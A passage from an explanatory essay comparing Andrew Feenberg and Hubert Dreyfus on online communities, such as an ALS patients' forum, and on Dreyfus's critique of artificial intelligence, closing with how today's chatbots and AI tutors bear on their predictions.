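Prodigy members also drew up demands and presented them to the charity that lobbied on their behalf. They wanted trials of drug combinations, and they wanted researchers to compare treated patients with the records of earlier patients instead of giving some participants a placebo. A patient with a few years to live might spend much of that time on a placebo. Feenberg submitted the study to a medical journal, which complained that the study had no "findings".

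Dreyfus had already allowed for forums like this one. He mentions online groups for parents of children with rare and incurable diseases, and counts them as part of the ethical life, where the internet can be useful. In the book's conclusion, he contrasts the online public with the marketplace of ancient Athens, where people argued about matters that affected them directly and then had to vote in public. The ALS patients were more like the Athenians than like Kierkegaard's newspaper readers, because they were arguing about trials they might enter.

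But the forum does count against Dreyfus's more sweeping claims, such as that commitments on the internet are "at best virtual commitments". The patients' commitment to changing the trials was as real as any a group could make in person. Their seriousness came from the disease, however, and the same software could have hosted a hobby forum with nothing at stake.

The case also complicates Dreyfus's argument from the body. He could say that the patients understood each other because their bodies were failing in the same way, which supports his view that understanding depends on having a body. But it also suggests that the bodies needn't be in the same place, and for people who can barely leave home, a text forum may be the only group they can attend. Feenberg had no comparison with patients who met in person, though, so he couldn't show that the online support was as good. Patients on Prodigy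 also couldn't offer each other physical comfort, such as holding a dying person's hand.

### Online groups as worlds

*The Internet as network, world, co-construction, and mode of governance* (Feenberg, 2019) gives a more philosophical account of what such groups have, based on Heidegger's idea of a world, the connected whole of meanings within which people deal with things and each other. A carpenter who walks into his workshop encounters the hammer, nails and bench together as parts of his work, rather than as separate objects. Feenberg thinks members of an online group enter a shared place in a similar way. Their archive holds their common history and gives the group a continuing identity, so to them it is more than stored data.

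He adds that this world is not a self-enclosed "second life". Members of a patients' forum, such as the ALS patients, bring their illnesses and their dealings with hospitals into the discussion. Feenberg doesn't mention Dreyfus here, but the point weakens the idea that people leave their bodies behind to live in cyberspace.

Feenberg's reply to the argument from the body is incomplete. He says that members of online communities feel pride and shame, look for comfort and sometimes find love, but he doesn't explain how they come to share a mood, which Dreyfus thinks is what makes a gathering matter. The friendly tone of the Prodigy transcripts suggests that written messages can convey some kind of mood. But it is hard to tell from a transcript whether everyone reading at home felt it, and felt that the others did too.

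### Surveillance, bots and Facebook

By 2019 Feenberg was much less cheerful about the internet as most people used it. Early online groups usually formed around a project, such as a class or a campaign, while social networks organised people around personal profiles. In terms Kierkegaard might have used about Copenhagen, Feenberg complains of a social space full of "trivialities and narcissistic posturing".

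The companies that run these networks also collect what members tell each other, even when they are comforting a friend, and sell it to advertisers. Feenberg also worries about political operators who use bots (automated accounts) and trolls posing as ordinary neighbours. He admits anonymity has always made bullying and open prejudice possible, and says it has now become a political force.

This brings his description of the internet much closer to Dreyfus's, but he still blames its design and ownership. He argues that people gathered on Facebook because everyone else was there, and that the company then made money from advertising by watching them. Dreyfus could answer that billions of people chose the shallow, low-risk version when others were available. Both explanations fit Facebook's growth, so we can't use that growth alone to choose between them. But it does show that someone has to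 be willing to maintain the four conditions. A convincing bot defeats warranting, and a company that sells personal data has little reason to keep a group's boundaries tight.

Feenberg wants governments to break up the internet monopolies, outlaw most sales of personal data and pay for decentralised social networks. He also wants platforms to identify and block bots. He thinks the older kind of group still exists. When he searched for ALS forums again for the 2019 article, he found dozens.

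## What did Feenberg make of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence?

Feenberg accepted the main point of Dreyfus's critique, but in *Transforming Technology* he took it from Winograd and Flores and barely mentioned Dreyfus. Dreyfus used the critique to ask whether a computer could understand anything, while Feenberg was more interested in what happens to people when engineers and managers assume that it can.

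### What Dreyfus thought was wrong with AI

Dreyfus took up artificial intelligence because his students told him his course was out of date. Brey recounts that Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at MIT in the early 1960s, while Marvin Minsky's laboratory there was trying to build a machine that could know and perceive. Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which hired Hubert to assess its AI programme. RAND published his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965 over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who ran the programme. That year Simon predicted that by 1985 computers would be able to do anything people could.

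Most researchers at the time worked on what Brey calls symbolic AI. A program of this kind stores information as symbols and follows rules that depend only on a symbol's form, so it can process the word "dog" without any idea of what a dog is. Dreyfus thought the approach relied on three assumptions:

- **Psychological:** people think by following rules of this kind.
- **Epistemological:** programmers could write down everything people understand as rules that hold in any context.
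- **Ontological:** the world people know consists of separate facts, which such rules can describe.

A researcher could give up the psychological assumption and still hope to build an intelligent machine, just as engineers built aeroplanes that don't flap their wings. But she would need the epistemological assumption, and it is hard to see how that could be true if the world didn't consist of separate facts.

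Dreyfus's main objection was the problem of relevance, or how a system can determine which facts matter. In a 1998 article, *Speaking the language of the computer*, he explains it with an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it in the pen. Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translation program would need a huge encyclopedia of such facts. Dreyfus thought even that wouldn't be enough. If someone whispers "The box is in the pen" in a James Bond film, the box may well be inside a writing pen. The usual sizes of boxes and pens haven't changed, but the audience no longer thinks they settle which kind of pen is meant.

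Around 1970 researchers tried to avoid the problem by giving programs very small worlds. Winograd's SHRDLU could discuss toy blocks on a table. Roger Schank wrote "scripts" for what happens in restaurants, and Minsky proposed "frames" for events such as birthday parties. But a program with a restaurant script and a birthday frame still has to work out what is going on when a waiter brings out a cake with candles. It would need a further frame that covered every everyday situation, and Dreyfus thought this was what Heidegger meant by a world.

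The philosopher Edmund Husserl had thought people could spell out this background as a system of beliefs. He spent 25 years trying, and at 75 called himself a perpetual beginner with an infinite task. Dreyfus thought Husserl was too optimistic. In his view, the background consists of social skills rather than beliefs, so people cannot even begin to write it out.

Dreyfus called using such skills "skilled coping". *Skillful coping with and through technologies* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) gives Dreyfus's example of a doorknob, which people turn on their way out without thinking about doors or what knobs are for. The body matters because much of this knowledge is a readiness to act. A person can handle an object to find out what it is, whereas Dreyfus said in 1967 that a computer had to recognise an object before it could handle it. People don't search through facts for the relevant ones, because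 they are already in a situation where some things stand out.

Coeckelbergh reads Dreyfus as saying that experts use no rules at all when exercising their expertise. He contrasts this with a weaker view, that experts use both rules and know-how, depending on the situation. The weaker view seems more plausible, since even experienced airline pilots use checklists. Dreyfus needs only this weaker view to argue against the claim that rules can capture everything.

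### What he did not claim

Dreyfus never said that machine intelligence was impossible, though people often reported that he had. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, trace the story that he thought no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. He had in fact written that a ten-year-old novice beat one particular program in October 1960. A program at MIT beat Dreyfus himself in 1967. The day after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Dreyfus said on television that he had always thought a computer could in principle play at that level.

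Martin and Williams find this mostly right. The 1965 report says that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and in chess they are. But a table in the same report lists chess among the "uncomputable games", so his critics had some excuse.

Dreyfus meant that computers couldn't master chess in practice. No machine can examine every possible game, since there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> by the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate. Programmers could instead write rules of thumb for ignoring pointless moves, but Dreyfus thought this would fail because experts can't put what they see on the board into rules. Martin and Williams point out that he missed another possibility. IBM's engineers used experts' know-how without asking them to explain it, by storing 700,000 grandmaster games in Deep Blue. When a position from one of those games came up, Deep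 Blue could favour moves that had worked before.

Dreyfus was just as guarded about language. In 1998 he wrote that computers that speak as people do were "not in principle impossible", but that there were good reasons to doubt anyone would build them "using current techniques". He was much firmer about one method, and called it a chimera to hope that a computer could hold a conversation if everything speakers share were treated as more information. He did not object only to rules. Sharkey, in *Dreyfus on AI*, follows the critique up to 2007 and finds that Dreyfus also attacked later kinds of AI for relying on the assumption that knowing something means having a representation of it.

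### Feenberg's computer: a medium between people

Feenberg included a section on AI in *Critical Theory of Technology* in 1991 and kept one in the 2002 revision, *Transforming Technology*. In the later book he distinguishes three things people call AI. The first is a type of program, useful for jobs such as analysing medical test results, and he sees no reason to expect progress there to slow soon. The second is a branch of psychology that treats the computer as a model of the mind, which he finds implausible but sometimes informative. The third, his main target, is what he calls an ideological movement, which encourages people to think of themselves as machines. He complains that people now "push each other's buttons" where once they might have fallen in love.

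Feenberg connects this with a dispute about automation at work. Shoshana Zuboff, in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), argued that managers could use computers either to replace skilled workers or to give workers more information and help them learn. Managers tended to replace them, since their own position depended on knowing more than the people under them. Larry Hirschhorn, who studied automated factories, added that complex systems always break down in ways their designers haven't foreseen. At one pulp factory the operators' real work was dealing with such surprises. Feenberg thinks the fantasies of a factory without workers and of a mechanical mind both appeal because they promise total control.

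Feenberg takes his alternative from Winograd and Flores. They drew on Heidegger and on the biologist Humberto Maturana, who held that the mind acts in the world before it forms any picture of it. On this view, expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to a problem) depend on a background of practical life that they can't account for. This is very close to Dreyfus's argument about relevance.

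Winograd and Flores wanted to change how people design software. Someone typing a letter hardly notices the word processor until it does something odd and she has to stop and deal with it as an object. Heidegger called this breakdown. Winograd and Flores thought designers should plan for breakdowns instead of trying to prevent them all. They also thought that expert systems had more in common with word processors than with minds. A word processor helps people do something, though nobody calls it intelligent. They concluded that a computer is "a structured dynamic communication medium" through which the programmer and the users communicate.

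Feenberg agrees with Dreyfus and adds that the choice of design is political. A system that makes decisions for people suits an organisation run from the top, while one that helps people talk to each other lets them organise themselves, as he had seen happen in computer conferences.

Dreyfus's argument doesn't depend on any of this politics. If he was right, a symbolic program would fail to understand a birthday party even in a society where workers owned all the computers. Feenberg's argument would still apply if machines were intelligent. He cites a 1950 warning by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. Wiener said it would be unwise to rely on a decision-making machine that couldn't learn, but that if it could learn, nobody could guarantee that people would find its decisions acceptable. Managers could also use a perfectly intelligent machine to take decisions away from their staff.

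Dreyfus also worried that bureaucracies increasingly made experts justify their judgements by listing factors and principles, and that good judgement was lost in the process. Feenberg would recognise this description of bureaucracies, but he would also ask who gains power when experts have to explain themselves this way.

Feenberg and Dreyfus both rejected a different complaint about computers, that they would corrupt human language. Heidegger had argued in 1962 that computers reduce language to signals. Feenberg replied that people have mostly used computer networks for informal conversation. Dreyfus thought programmers were no more likely to talk in code at home than mathematicians were to use formulas when choosing a restaurant.

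Feenberg later made two blunter statements about what computers can do. In his 2008 talk on online education, he said that humans are best at dealing with unexpected situations, while computers can organise large amounts of data. He took this from business books that recommended combining the two, and concluded that teachers should run the discussion while the network supplied the material. In the interview published in 2015, while discussing science fiction with Jandrić, he said that AI and nanotechnology were built on "fictional promises that will never be fulfilled". This is much more sweeping than anything he said about AI programs in 2002, and he didn't say which promises he meant.

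### Two uses of Heidegger

Dreyfus and Feenberg both relied on Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), which describes people absorbed in using tools, for their views on computers. They disagreed about Heidegger's later work on technology. Feenberg had little use for it, and he remarks that Winograd and Flores had no use for it either.

Feenberg charges Heidegger with essentialism, the view that modern technology has one nature regardless of how people design or use it. If that were true, people could hope to free themselves from technology but not to reform it. Thomson, citing Dreyfus, denies that Heidegger held this view.

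Dreyfus called a better attitude to technology a "free relation", a phrase he took from Heidegger. People who have it use devices but can let go of them at any time. Thomson's example is the Amish, some of whom leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt family life. They sometimes live with a new device for years before deciding whether it will hold the community together, and have accepted electric barbecues but not cars. Thomson admits in a note that pacemakers and hearing aids are exceptions, since people can't let go of them so freely.

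Feenberg's first reply, *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000), describes Heidegger's work as "clouded by nostalgia", despite his followers' efforts to make him sound progressive. Feenberg wanted to keep only what Heidegger says about everyday technical practice. He used it to explain how people at the bottom of a system find their own uses for what those at the top control. He noted that Heidegger never used it this way.

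The Amish example supports Feenberg more than Thomson seems to notice. A community that argues about phones and sets terms for their use exercises something close to what Feenberg calls democratic control, though it doesn't design the phones. A free relation to technology is also easier for some people than for others. Someone who dislikes chatbots can stop using them at home, but she can't do much about one her employer installs.

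The argument over Heidegger has continued without much progress. A review of Thomson's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with him that Heidegger's ideas call for changes to actual technologies, but concedes that Heidegger may not be concrete enough for Feenberg's purposes. Li and Hu (2025) write that the long dispute between philosophers who study particular technologies and those who defend Heidegger's more general approach "has yielded scant results".

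### What has happened to their expectations

In 1998 Dreyfus thought there might never be good programs for talking to a computer in ordinary language. With the programs he knew, users had to learn by trial and error which English sentences would work. He also thought people might have to start writing their cheques in a special script, because computers couldn't read handwriting.

Both expectations were wrong. By late 2026, people routinely talk in ordinary language to chatbots, which have no trouble with a sentence like Bar-Hillel's. AI systems also finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They prove difficult new theorems in a form that a computer can check line by line, so Martin and Williams' remark that deductive logic wasn't ChatGPT's strongest suit is out of date too.

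Dreyfus's objection to rules has held up better than his forecasts. Engineers got computers to talk by training neural networks, which adjust themselves to patterns in examples, on enormous amounts of text, rather than by writing down common sense as rules. In 2002 Feenberg called such networks a field "still in its infancy", but he thought they resembled human thought more than ordinary computers did.

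The success of these networks is harder to reconcile with Dreyfus's claim about the body. He thought people know what is relevant because they have bodies and grow up among other people's practices, yet a chatbot without either can distinguish a playpen from a writing pen. Martin and Williams offer a partial defence. They see Deep Blue's stored games as a deposit of human intelligence from players who couldn't have explained all their moves. ChatGPT similarly depends on what people have written and on the people who prompt it. They call the combination an "extended-mind cyborg".

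This explains where a chatbot's apparent common sense comes from, but it doesn't show that every competent speaker needs a body. The comparison with Deep Blue is also loose, because Deep Blue looked up positions that had occurred before, while a chatbot can answer a question nobody has ever asked. Chess programs also no longer need records of human games. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing only against itself.

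Dreyfus could still deny that a chatbot understands the story about the toy box. He might say that it gives the right answer but doesn't care whether John gets his toys back, or about anything else. Success at language tasks doesn't refute this. But Dreyfus had also used the failures of AI as evidence for his view of understanding, and his defenders can no longer cite failures at language or chess.

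Feenberg's division of labour from 2008 is out of date as well, since AI systems now cope with many unexpected problems during long tasks. His "never" was wrong if he meant the promise of machines that can converse and solve hard intellectual problems, but it may yet be right about the promise of total control. The idea of the computer as a medium also fits a chatbot less well than it fitted an expert system. No programmer writes the chatbot's replies or knows them in advance, so it is odd to say that the user is communicating with the programmer. However, the company still decides how the chatbot behaves, and its choices affect everyone who uses it.

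AI tutors raise a problem for Feenberg's defence of teachers. He objected to automated courses largely because they left out the exchange between teacher and student, and said that earlier teaching software "could never offer a really convincing substitute" for it. Plato's complaint that a text can't answer questions doesn't apply to an AI tutor, which can. Feenberg would now need a reason why the teacher should be human. He has the start of one, since he thought that removing teachers from education would change how one generation communicates with the next.

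Comparing exam results wouldn't settle this for Feenberg, who said in 2008 that tests of content are a contentious measure of what education produces. His point about the purpose of education is fair, but universities still need to know whether students learn more with an AI tutor, and they could find out with a good trial.

Feenberg's question about who controls teaching doesn't depend on how good the tutor is. He recalls that after a meeting at San Diego State University about a plan to wire the classrooms, he asked the Chancellor what kind of teaching the investment was meant to support. The Chancellor said they had the engineering plan and it was up to the faculty to figure out what to do with it.
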